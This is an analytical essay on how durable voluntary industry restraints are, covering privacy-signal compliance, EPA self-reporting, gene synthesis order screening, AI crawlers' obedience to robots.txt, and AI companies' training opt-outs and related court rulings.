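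Later evidence is mixed. In 2026 the auditing firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian internet address with the signal switched on. The major platforms kept tracking in a majority of cases, according to PYMNTS, and webXray called the result "industrial-scale noncompliance" (The Markup, *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds*, 2026). The firm has an interest in finding violations because it sells its tool to lawyers who sue over them (Pixel Envy, *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*). In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues judge that compliance is improving steadily but slowly, and they blame the failure of Do Not Track on its dependence on self-regulation. One of them, Zimmeck, is assessing a signal he helped to invent. He also worked on *Websites'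 Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which stresses the need for effective enforcement, particularly against large publishers.

The two signals come close to a controlled comparison because they work in nearly the same way and only Global Privacy Control has law behind it. But some of its advantage may come from making a narrower request and arriving a decade later, when the public knew more about tracking. The audits also show that many companies still treat the signal as optional when they are legally required to honor it but unlikely to be penalized for ignoring it.

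Individual companies now provide a better test. A business that honours the signal for Californians has already paid for the software, and it can decide whether to honour it for people in states that don't require it. Some NAI members have asked whether they should. NAI staff found many members moving towards giving everyone in the country the same rights, particularly the right to opt out, as they weighed the burden of keeping separate notices for each state. These companies may find it cheaper to extend a restraint to everyone than to apply it only where the law requires it. Such a restraint could easily survive the repeal of one state's law, for reasons that have little to do with a commitment to privacy.

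### Air pollution: being watched and being threatened

In the privacy cases, the FTC supplied and withdrew both the threat of new rules and ordinary scrutiny, so their effects can't be separated. Short and Toffel's study of American factories under the Clean Air Act does separate them. The commitment they examined came from an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A facility that reports a violation under this policy is in effect committing to police itself. That commitment may be sincere, or the facility may report something minor to gain goodwill and change nothing.

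Short and Toffel found that facilities followed through on self-regulation better when they were under close surveillance, and worse when they faced explicit threats or had poor compliance records. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace conventional enforcement.

The finding about threats is hard to explain with the simple regulatory-threat model, in which a greater threat produces more restraint regardless of the company's motive. A threat may only get a company to make a commitment. Once the company has signed and the regulator has moved on, the company has what it wanted, and doing the promised work is an extra cost. Short and Toffel also argue that coercion can undermine a company's sense that compliance is the right thing to do.

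A less psychological explanation is that threats bring in reluctant companies without making willing ones less likely to follow through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 factories would commit themselves without being threatened, and that 30 of them improve. The regulator then threatens the other 60, all of which sign, and 12 of them improve. Follow-through is 75% among the volunteers and 20% among the factories that signed under threat, yet the threat has done no harm and has raised the number of improved factories from 30 to 42. On Short and Toffel's account, some of the 60 might have done better if the regulator had asked them to sign without threatening them. Regulators would want to know which explanation is right before giving up threats. It matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, because both explanations imply that promises made under threat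 deserve less trust.

Surveillance is a different kind of pressure because it continues after a company signs up. It makes the company more likely to be caught if it breaks its promises. When regulators watch competitors too, a careful factory is also less likely to lose business to a careless one. This suggests that a voluntary practice is most vulnerable when inspections stop, even if existing laws and threats remain in place. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) had standards and a complaints procedure, but outsiders could not tell whether members followed them.

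The study still does not test what happens when pressure is removed, and regulators choose whom to watch, so closely watched factories may differ from the rest in ways not captured in the data. More importantly, the Clean Air Act applied to every facility throughout, so the companies were volunteering to check their own compliance with a law under which they could still be punished. Purely voluntary practices lack that legal backing, so these results probably overstate how well they would last.

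### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Customers send gene synthesis companies a genetic sequence as text and receive the DNA by post. Most orders are for routine research, but someone could try to assemble a dangerous virus this way. In 2009 a group of leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. Before shipping an order, members compare its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have a specialist review anything suspicious. The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

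No American law required screening when the consortium formed. The government issued guidance recommending it in 2010 and updated that guidance in 2023, but suppliers were free to ignore both versions. On paper, then, screening is a voluntary practice that has lasted a long time in a competitive industry.

Screening DNA orders is done mostly by software, and the main expense is paying trained biologists to examine the matches. That cost depends on the number of suspicious orders, not on what the customer pays, so it takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. A hypothetical average screening cost of $5 an order would add 1% to a $500 gene but 10% to a $50 fragment. Members also lose some sales to suppliers that ask fewer questions. But an attack that used mail-order DNA would damage the whole industry and almost certainly bring strict regulation. This gives a large supplier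 a reason to screen even if nobody is pressing it to, which helps explain why screening has survived.

A supplier outside the consortium can leave the cost of screening to others and still benefit from the industry's reputation. It can also undo much of the protection, because a buyer turned away by one company can try the next. Some non-members screen too, and membership doesn't show how well a company screens. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT reported in 2024 that it had ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 of them shipped. A supplier can run every check and still miss a disguised sequence, so this doesn't mean that the 36 had stopped screening. But it shows that a procedure that is easy to evade may provide little safety even if companies keep following it.

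For most of the history of gene synthesis screening, no important incentive to screen disappeared, so there was also no test of whether suppliers would continue without one. Government pressure grew instead. In an April 2024 framework, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers could still decline, but they would lose those customers, so a practice that had rested largely on reputation now had a direct commercial reward.

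The reward then became uncertain. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. On 5 May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. The May order also called for stronger enforcement, so suppliers had reason to expect that a requirement would return. A company expecting that would be foolish to dismantle its screening to save money for a few months, so continued screening during the gap would be weak evidence of what it would do if the government lost interest permanently.

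Investigators could learn more about how gene synthesis suppliers behave from disguised test orders than from membership lists or published protocols. They could send the same kinds of sequence to the same suppliers before and after a change in federal policy to see whether conduct had changed. They would need to include companies that sell mostly outside the United States, which have less to gain from an American purchasing rule, and to allow for improvements in screening software over the same period.

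## Whether AI crawlers still obey robots.txt

Website owners can test whether AI companies obey robots.txt by publishing a rule in the file and checking their server logs for bots that broke it. Tests published in 2025 suggest that the large American AI companies mostly obeyed the file when they gathered training data. Bots that load a page to answer someone's question have a worse record, and in December 2025 OpenAI stopped promising that its bots of this kind would obey the file.

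### How the file works

The convention dates from 1994, according to Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*. The owner puts a plain text file at the top level of the site. A three-line file could read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name two of OpenAI's bots. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training data. ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, which loads a page because someone asked ChatGPT a question. The third line is a request for both to stay off the whole site, since every page's path begins with a slash. "Disallow: /secret/" would apply only to that folder. An asterisk in place of a name makes a rule apply to every bot the file doesn't name, and Calvano found at least one such rule in 97.4% of files.

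A compliant crawler downloads robots.txt first, looks for the rules under its own name and skips the addresses they forbid. These checks happen in the crawler's own code, so if a bot requests a forbidden page anyway, the server sends it unless the owner has set up a separate block. The convention became an internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an honour-based system.

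### The bargain with search engines

Site owners first used robots.txt to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. Most of them wanted search engines to visit, because search engines sent readers. The engines had little reason to ignore robots.txt, since few owners refused them and an engine that ignored a refusal risked losing access to pages it would need to revisit for years. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker describe the bargain as "we crawl you, and you get referrals". They work for Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than 20% of web domains.

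OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promised that their AI bots would honour robots.txt, as Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) note. But a crawler that collects training data sends the site no visitors in return, and a chatbot that looks up a page may link to it without many people clicking.

The most detailed figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that the company's client sites received 454 visits from Google for every 100 pages Google's crawler fetched in the second quarter of 2024, and 312 a year later. AI applications sent one visitor for every 135 pages they fetched to answer questions, or about 0.74 per 100. Google's rate was about 400 times as high, though the comparison is rough because Google often reuses pages it has already stored. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing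 web scraping* reports that the click-through rate from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth.

Many website owners responded by blocking AI crawlers. PPC Land, a trade publication for online marketers, reports that the share of the 1,000 most popular websites blocking OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, rose from 5% at its launch in August 2023 to 35.7% a year later. Calvano found rules for GPTBot on only about 21% of the top 1,000 in July 2025, so the true level is uncertain, but both figures are far above 5%.

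Each additional site that refuses AI crawlers increases the data companies give up by obeying robots.txt, just as Microsoft increased the tracking advertisers had to give up when it turned on Do Not Track by default. Search engines obeyed robots.txt for decades, but site owners seldom asked them to give up anything they badly wanted, so their record is weak evidence of how well the practice would hold up if obeying required a larger sacrifice.

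Publishers can also block AI crawlers to bargain for a licensing deal. By mid-2025 OpenAI had almost 40 licensing agreements with publishers, and Liu and colleagues noticed some sites removing their restrictions on AI crawlers, probably after signing such agreements. The price of a licence depends partly on whether AI companies obey robots.txt, because a company that can take the content anyway has little reason to pay for it.

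### What the measurements found

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tracked 130 bots that identify themselves as they visited 36 websites over 40 days. The researchers also changed the robots.txt file on one of the sites to compare how the same bots behaved under different rules. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

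The first result would make sense if operators weigh what they would lose by complying, since a crawler that slows down still gets the pages but one that leaves gets nothing. The second may reflect carelessness more than defiance, since a bot that never reads the file doesn't receive the owner's instructions, though the outcome for the owner is the same. The experiment is limited because it changed the rules on only one site, and a news publisher might attract different bots. The logs also identify each visitor by the name it gives, which may be another company's.

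Liu and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, set up their own websites and recorded which AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt. They listed 24 names that AI companies use in robots.txt and could test eight of the bots behind them. Seven complied: GPTBot and ChatGPT-User from OpenAI, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. The test could not cover bots that never visited, and a company might treat a small research site differently from a large newspaper. But the researchers controlled both the rules and the logs, and they had no product to sell. The ChatGPT-User result is particularly useful because they published it in October 2025, two months before OpenAI changed its policy.

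TollBit's figures look much worse. In the last quarter of 2024, 3.3% of the AI bot requests it recorded were for pages that robots.txt disallowed for that bot. By the second quarter of 2025, the share had risen to 13.26%. An earlier TollBit report counted more than 26 million such requests in March 2025. TollBit named OpenAI, Meta, Perplexity, Amazon and ByteDance among the companies whose bots sometimes bypassed robots.txt.

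The share of bot requests that violate robots.txt can rise because more sites refuse bots, even if the bots behave the same way. Suppose that a bot ignores robots.txt completely and visits 100 sites equally often. If 10 of those sites forbid it one year and 40 the next, the share of its requests that break a rule rises from 10% to 40%. Publishers on TollBit's network added more refusals during the period, which probably explains part of the fourfold rise. A better measure would compare a bot's visits to a site before and after the site refused it, as the Duke researchers did.

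TollBit also sells controls that block or charge bots, which gives it an interest in showing that robots.txt alone isn't enough. Its sample was about 400 partner websites in mid-2025 (Buttle, 2025, *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites*). TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey robots.txt. That is a reasonable way to measure what publishers experience, but it doesn't show how often operators break their promises.

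Press accounts conflict on how often TollBit found AI bots ignoring robots.txt in the last quarter of 2025. Digiday and TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* both give 30%, while other accounts give 13%. The lower number may be the second-quarter figure of 13.26%, repeated by mistake, but that is a guess. Depending on which number is right, the rate either stayed about the same between the second and fourth quarters or more than doubled.

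In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached forbidden addresses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. This figure covers only one region and one kind of bot, so it can't extend the earlier series or show that behaviour improved after the quarter when the rate was 30%. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, from the search company You.com, stood out because each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, but more sites forbid it than any other bot of its type. PPC Land (2026) points out that a bot can't break a rule if no site has named it, so a low count may only mean that the bot is obscure.

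Other evidence suggests that robots.txt still has some effect. TollBit found that 52.5% of its American sites blocked GPTBot in mid-2025, compared with 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites, and that the Asia-Pacific sites received more than three times as many AI requests on average. Differences in language and subject could explain part of that gap. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss appeared in data on human browsing, and if blocking caused it, at least some important bots must have obeyed.

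The San Diego test and TollBit's logs are hardest to reconcile for ChatGPT-User, which complied with robots.txt in the test but was among the worst offenders in the logs. Digiday reports that 42% of the bot's page loads in the last quarter of 2025 came from sites that had explicitly refused it. OpenAI may have changed the bot between the two measurements, or the bot may have behaved differently on large commercial sites. OpenAI still promised compliance for the first 69 of that quarter's 92 days, so if TollBit's figure is right, many of the violations probably came before OpenAI changed its published rules.

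### *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*

Judge Stein's ruling of 15 December 2025 depended on the anti-circumvention section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which owns sites including Mashable and CNET, alleged that GPTBot had circumvented such a measure by ignoring its robots.txt files.

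Stein (2025) explained in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a plaintiff has to show two things. First, the measure must normally require visitors to supply some information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in, as a password does. Second, the defendant must have disabled or got past the measure, for example by decrypting a scrambled file. Ziff Davis failed on both points because a crawler can load a page covered by robots.txt just by disregarding a request, which doesn't disable anything.

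Before that ruling, Ziff Davis had asked to amend its complaint, partly to add that reputable operators program their bots to obey robots.txt by default. On 18 December, Stein decided that this made no difference, because the file stops a bot only if the bot's maker chooses to program it to read and obey the file. The file therefore remains a request, no matter how many makers do this. Stein did not need to reconsider whether OpenAI had circumvented anything after deciding that point.

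Ziff Davis's proposed amendment also alleged, more seriously, that OpenAI encouraged website owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, that its employees then found that compliance hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files. Judges assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true when they decide whether a case can go ahead, and Stein did so here. No court has found that OpenAI did any of this. If it did, OpenAI stopped complying with robots.txt while its written policy remained in place, and before any judge had ruled on the claim.

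The decision covers one section of one law. Ziff Davis's main copyright claims went ahead, and the parties were still fighting over related claims in June 2026, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. A website owner might also sue for trespass, on the ground that an unwelcome bot interferes with its servers, or under computer-fraud law. The Supreme Court has suggested that access to a website can depend on whether technological "gates" are up or down, and it isn't clear that robots.txt counts as a gate. Law professor Eric Goldman writes on his blog that Stein's reasoning casts "a little doubt" on that idea, and that a scraper would do well to cite it.

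Other judges may also disagree with Stein, whose decision does not bind them. Plaintiffs in several other cases are making the same argument, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). Stein had to distinguish a 2007 case from Pennsylvania, in which a robots.txt file did count as a technological measure. In that case the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, enforced the file by refusing to show users the pages it covered, whereas nothing enforced the request in Stein's case.

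### The promise OpenAI dropped and the one it kept

On 9 December, six days before the first ruling, OpenAI changed its crawler documentation. The old version presented robots.txt as a way to manage all three of its main bots. The new version listed only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. For the third bot, ChatGPT-User, OpenAI wrote that because a person initiates the visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". This withdrew a promise without saying what the bot would do instead, so PPC Land went further than the wording when it concluded that the bot would now ignore the file.

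The change came before the ruling, so the ruling can't simply have caused it. OpenAI might have acted because it expected to win, since it had asked Stein on 30 July, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), to dismiss the claim. But that doesn't fit well with how OpenAI has treated GPTBot, the bot Ziff Davis's claim concerned. OpenAI has kept its promise about GPTBot, and still tells owners in its documentation that they can use robots.txt to mark their content as off limits for training. If OpenAI were dropping restraints as soon as the law allowed, it would more likely have started with the bot in the lawsuit.

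Competition is a more plausible reason. If a fetcher obeys a refusal, the person waiting for an answer doesn't get one and can ask a rival's assistant instead. Customers don't notice when a training crawler skips a site, because the model still learns from many others. Rivals were also less strict. Liu and colleagues had already recorded that Meta did not promise in its documentation that its fetcher would comply. OpenAI's only stated reason was that a person initiates the visit, so the role of competition is an inference.

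OpenAI's remaining promise that GPTBot will obey robots.txt isn't strong evidence of principle either. The company still faces copyright suits from publishers and wants to sign licences with them. It also operates in Europe, where some machine-readable opt-outs carry legal weight. Stein's decision weakened one incentive to comply but left these in place. TollBit's figures also can't isolate the decision's effect, because only 17 days of 2025 fell on or after 15 December and the 2026 figures measure something else.

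### Whether a page loaded for one person counts as crawling

The large operators have split over user-triggered fetchers. The table gives their stated policies, which may differ from what their bots do.

| Operator | Crawlers for training or search | Fetchers that act on a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot follow robots.txt | The rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User |
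| Perplexity | PerplexityBot follows it | Perplexity-User generally ignores it |
| Google | Google's crawlers follow it | Google-Agent and similar fetchers generally ignore it |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot follow it | Claude-User follows it |

Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land. Perplexity promises that PerplexityBot obeys robots.txt, but publishers have often complained that the bot ignores their instructions.

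The case for the exemption starts with the fact that web browsers have never consulted robots.txt before loading a page. A person who asks an assistant to open and summarise a page is arguably making the same visit with a different tool. Website owners wrote their rules for programs that follow links on their own schedule, and OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl automatically. If the file applied to every tool a reader uses, an owner could in effect choose the reader's software, including screen readers for blind people.

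Publishers reply that the assistant takes the text without the person ever visiting the site, so the person sees neither the advertisements nor the subscription offer. When an owner disallows "ChatGPT-User" by name in robots.txt, it is also hard to argue that the owner had only traditional crawlers in mind.

TollBit's tests of how AI assistants store pages help show how far the comparison with a browser holds. TollBit built a page whose contents changed every second, then used different accounts to ask several assistants for the latest version. ChatGPT fetched the page once and gave the same copy to other users for about 30 minutes. Claude kept serving its first copy for more than 16 days, until the test ended. Gemini stored a separate copy for each account and kept it for about 15 minutes. Gemini fits the comparison better because a browser also stores pages only for the person using it.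 An assistant that uses a page fetched for one user to answer others is doing part of a search engine's job, though sharing copies also spares the website some traffic.

The exemption is most convincing when someone asks for a particular page. It is much less convincing when someone asks a general question and the assistant chooses which pages to load, since the user may never have heard of those sites. OpenAI's wording covers both cases. A narrower rule could exempt pages the user asks for and apply robots.txt to pages the assistant chooses. This would address much of the publishers' complaint without letting them decide which software their readers use.

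A large company can offer an AI assistant and still promise to obey robots.txt, as Anthropic does. That promise probably shuts Anthropic out of fewer sites than it would OpenAI. In early 2026, 9% of European sites and 26% of North American sites on TollBit's network refused Claude-User, while far more refused ChatGPT-User. In a test, TollBit saw Claude-User check robots.txt before loading the page, but the file didn't forbid anything, so the test could not show whether the bot would have obeyed a refusal.

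Anthropic's promise is also limited to three named bots. A separate page deals with the browsers that Anthropic hosts so Claude can carry out tasks for users. If assistants do more of their work through such browsers, the promise will cover less of what Anthropic's software does on the web, even if the company keeps it.

OpenAI's promise covers a shrinking share of the traffic. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, AI companies fetched about 15% fewer pages for training on TollBit's network and about 33% more for answering questions. A publisher may therefore find that OpenAI still honours the rule about training, but that a bot outside the rule is causing the loss of readers, which worries the publisher more. In July 2026 the advertising trade body IAB Australia advised its industry that robots.txt is not a reliable control for bots that act in real time on a user's behalf.

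### From requests to blocks

A site owner who can't rely on crawlers to obey robots.txt can block them instead. Cloudflare is well placed to do this for its customers because their traffic passes through its network first. In September 2024 it gave customers free reports on which AI crawlers visited their sites, and in December it let them automatically block crawlers that disobeyed robots.txt. In July 2025 it added a one-click block on AI bots and a marketplace for charging them.

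A year later Cloudflare divided AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training, and announced new default settings from 15 September 2026. For new domains, the network blocks Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and continues to allow Search bots (Cloudflare, 2026). Owners can change these settings. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement suggests the owner wants a person to see the page. They name ChatGPT-User as an example of an Agent bot, so it is blocked on these pages by default, whether or not OpenAI thinks robots.txt applies to it.

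Default settings matter because many site owners never write rules of their own. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it did, though most did not trust AI companies to obey it.

Robots.txt relies on AI companies to restrain themselves and accept any resulting disadvantage, whereas a network block lets the site owner enforce the restriction, often through a company that sells the service. Cloudflare is one such company, and it has as much reason as TollBit to emphasise the weakness of voluntary rules. The blocking services that Liu and colleagues tested worked from incomplete lists of crawlers and could not stop AI training by Meta, Google or the data company Webz.io. Anthropic also warns that owners who block its network addresses may prevent its bots from reading their robots.txt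 files.

Blocking crawlers may nevertheless restore some of the legal pressure that Stein's decision removed, because a publisher would have a stronger case against anyone who circumvents the block. Stein dismissed the claim because nothing prevented the crawler from reaching the page. A system that turns bots away is much closer to the access controls that the anti-circumvention law protects, and in the Reddit case a federal court has already let claims proceed over an access-control system run by Google.

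Cloudflare also rewards good behavior by giving "Verified" status to bots that identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. It blocks unverified bots by default, so an AI company that loses this status could lose access to a large part of the web, a penalty that Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". A company that complies to keep its status would be responding to a new outside incentive, and outsiders could learn little from its compliance about what it would do without one.

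This pressure is weakest on Google. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, and it accounted for 39% of all AI and search crawling in mid-2025, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Under the September rules, customers who block Training also block Googlebot unless they opt out of that change. Lee and Becker want companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, which would let site owners refuse one use without refusing the other. But Google sent 84.1% of the visitors who came to TollBit's sites from elsewhere on the web in mid-2025. Few publishers can risk blocking its crawler, so Google has much less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to do what they ask.

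## Whether companies honour requests to keep data out of training

Site owners can use a crawler rule to ask a bot to stay away, but an AI company may still get their pages in other ways. A search engine may have collected a page with the owner's permission, or a third party may have copied it years ago. With an opt-out, the owner asks the company not to train on the material, however the company got it.

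Google introduced an opt-out called Google-Extended in September 2023. Site owners list it in robots.txt as they would a crawler, though no crawler has that name. Googlebot still fetches the page for search, and Google promises not to train its Gemini models on the page. Outsiders can't tell from server logs whether Google keeps that promise, so they depend mostly on company statements, regulators and courts.

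### Why opt-outs mostly apply to future models

A language model learns by making a very large number of small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In simplified form, each correction is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)

where wₜ stands for the parameters at step t, Bₜ for the batch of text used at that step, L for the model's error on that batch, and η for the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the model moves the opposite way.

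Each correction depends on wₜ, and therefore on every earlier batch. If a novel was in the first batch, leaving it out would change the second correction, which would change the third, and so on to the end of training, so engineers can't simply subtract the novel's contribution afterwards. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it, at roughly the original cost. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never seen a text, but it is hard to prove that no trace remains.

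Companies apply opt-outs to the next model. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), the company considers website owners' preferences each time it trains a new model. Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could not feasibly remove material already in its models, and the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) does not require it to try. An illustrator who opts out a month after training ends has no protection until the next model is released, and the company can keep selling the old one in the meantime.

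A photographer can opt out her own website, but that does not cover copies of her pictures on other sites, such as a magazine's. The British order also lets Google use open datasets that contain copies of opted-out pages. Publishers called this a loophole, and the CMA answered that such datasets are available to anyone.

### Media Manager and the Spawning lists

In May 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that many creators don't control the sites where their work appears, and announced a tool called Media Manager. Creators would tell OpenAI what they owned, and the tool would find it in text, images, audio and video from many sources. OpenAI aimed to have it in place "by 2025". In June OpenAI (2024) told the US Copyright Office that it planned a worldwide launch in early 2025 and was exploring whether other AI developers could use the tool.

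OpenAI's Media Manager missed its deadline. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool after a last update the previous August. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority". *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a new opt-out, does not mention Media Manager. The new opt-out works only for people who control a website, so it doesn't solve the problem Media Manager was meant to address.

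Fading pressure can't explain why OpenAI failed to deliver Media Manager, because authors and newspapers were suing the company throughout. The project may have been too hard, since OpenAI had warned that it would need cutting-edge research. But OpenAI also got much of the tool's benefit by announcing it, because it could describe the tool to regulators and critics before it had to build it or give up any data. Since Media Manager never became a practice, it is better evidence about how far to trust an announced restraint than about how long restraints last.

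In December 2022, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour opt-outs collected by Spawning, a start-up whose website let artists search for their pictures in a dataset used to train the generator. By March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out works, mostly submitted in bulk through image platforms. The promise covered version 3, which came out in 2024, but not earlier versions, which anyone could download. Stability didn't publish a list of the images it trained on, so outsiders can't check whether it excluded the opted-out works.

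### What Google-Extended left out

Google-Extended, which let publishers opt out of AI training, covered only training by Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. In May 2025, Eli Collins, a DeepMind vice president, testified in the US government's antitrust case over search. A government lawyer asked whether Google's search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out. "Correct - for use in search," Collins replied, as Alba reports in *Google can train search AI with web content after AI opt-out*. Publishers could keep their pages out of search AI only by leaving Google Search.

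The lawyer also produced an internal document from August 2024, which recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, or fragments of text, because publishers had opted out. This is some of the best public evidence that an AI company has honoured opt-outs even when it meant giving up a lot of data, because Google hadn't written the document to reassure publishers. The 160 billion tokens were probably only part of Google's data, since OpenAI has described training on trillions of words. The figures also show how much data the search division stood to gain from its exemption.

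Google has since closed much of this gap under pressure from the CMA. In October 2025, the regulator gave Google a special status that let the CMA impose rules on the company's search business, and in January 2026 it proposed rules on AI. The same day as the proposal, Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out of those features. By March, Google said it was "developing" one, as Search Engine Journal noted.

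The first proposal covered grounding in search, which means giving a model current web pages to draw on as it writes an answer. It did not cover fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Publishers warned that Google could fine-tune on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google objected that a fine-tuning control had nothing to do with lost traffic and could make its rankings worse. But it later confirmed that it could avoid reintroducing material withheld through Google-Extended when it fine-tuned models used only for search AI. The final order, of 3 June 2026, required a fine-tuning control. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* now directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of those models.

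Although the order is British, Google offered its new switch for search AI features to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google had to give British publishers figures on clicks from AI features by 3 December, but in November it had not confirmed whether publishers elsewhere would get them, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (2026). Without the figures, publishers can't tell how many readers they would lose by opting out, and the head of one publishing company told a reporter that "everyone is holding off." Google loses little by offering an opt-out that few publishers will risk using.

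### Copyrighted characters in Sora

OpenAI moved much faster when film studios complained. It launched Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and users were soon making clips of famous cartoon characters. Studios had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights-holders finer control, closer to the opt-in rule Sora already applied to real people's likenesses. In December Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora use its characters, according to PYMNTS.

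Outside pressure strengthened this practice within days, while Media Manager was already nine months late. One reason is that the Sora change applied to the model's output, and OpenAI can block requests for a character without retraining anything. It didn't promise to remove the characters from the training data. Studios can also afford longer lawsuits than most illustrators can, and they have more to sell.

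### Opt-outs that European law requires

In the European Union, a proper opt-out has legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to them. Rights-holders can withdraw that permission by reserving their rights, which for online material they must do in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. American law has no equivalent duty to honour opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract* argues that OpenAI's 2024 promises to creators mostly presented compliance with this European rule as a company mission.

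The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to obeying robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs, not bypassing paywalls, and keeping their crawlers away from known piracy sites. They also agree to take steps against output that infringes copyright and to give rights-holders a way to complain. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both are still bound by the Act and the directive.

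European law may also protect opt-outs in America, much as state privacy laws have led some businesses to extend the same rights nationwide. A developer that uses one training set worldwide may find it easier to remove a work everywhere once its owner has opted out, however American courts rule.

### The American fair-use rulings

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying (especially whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The owner's consent isn't one of the listed factors. If training is fair use, a company can generally train on a work even if its owner has refused, so a broad ruling for AI companies would remove a major reason to honour opt-outs.

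Two federal judges in California ruled in the same week of June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. According to LexisNexis, this is the largest known copyright payout in US history. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

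Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after that decision, but Judge Vince Chhabria thought training without permission would usually be illegal. His main concern was that a model could flood the market with competing books and reduce sales of the originals, even if it copied none of their sentences. The writers suing Meta had offered too little evidence of this. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" by the other side, and notes that nobody had taken the fair-use ruling to an early appeal by July 2026.

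The judges disagreed about harm to the market, and neither had to decide whether a company may ignore an opt-out. By February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster saw judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but still sharply divided on other issues (*AI Trends for 2026*, 2026).

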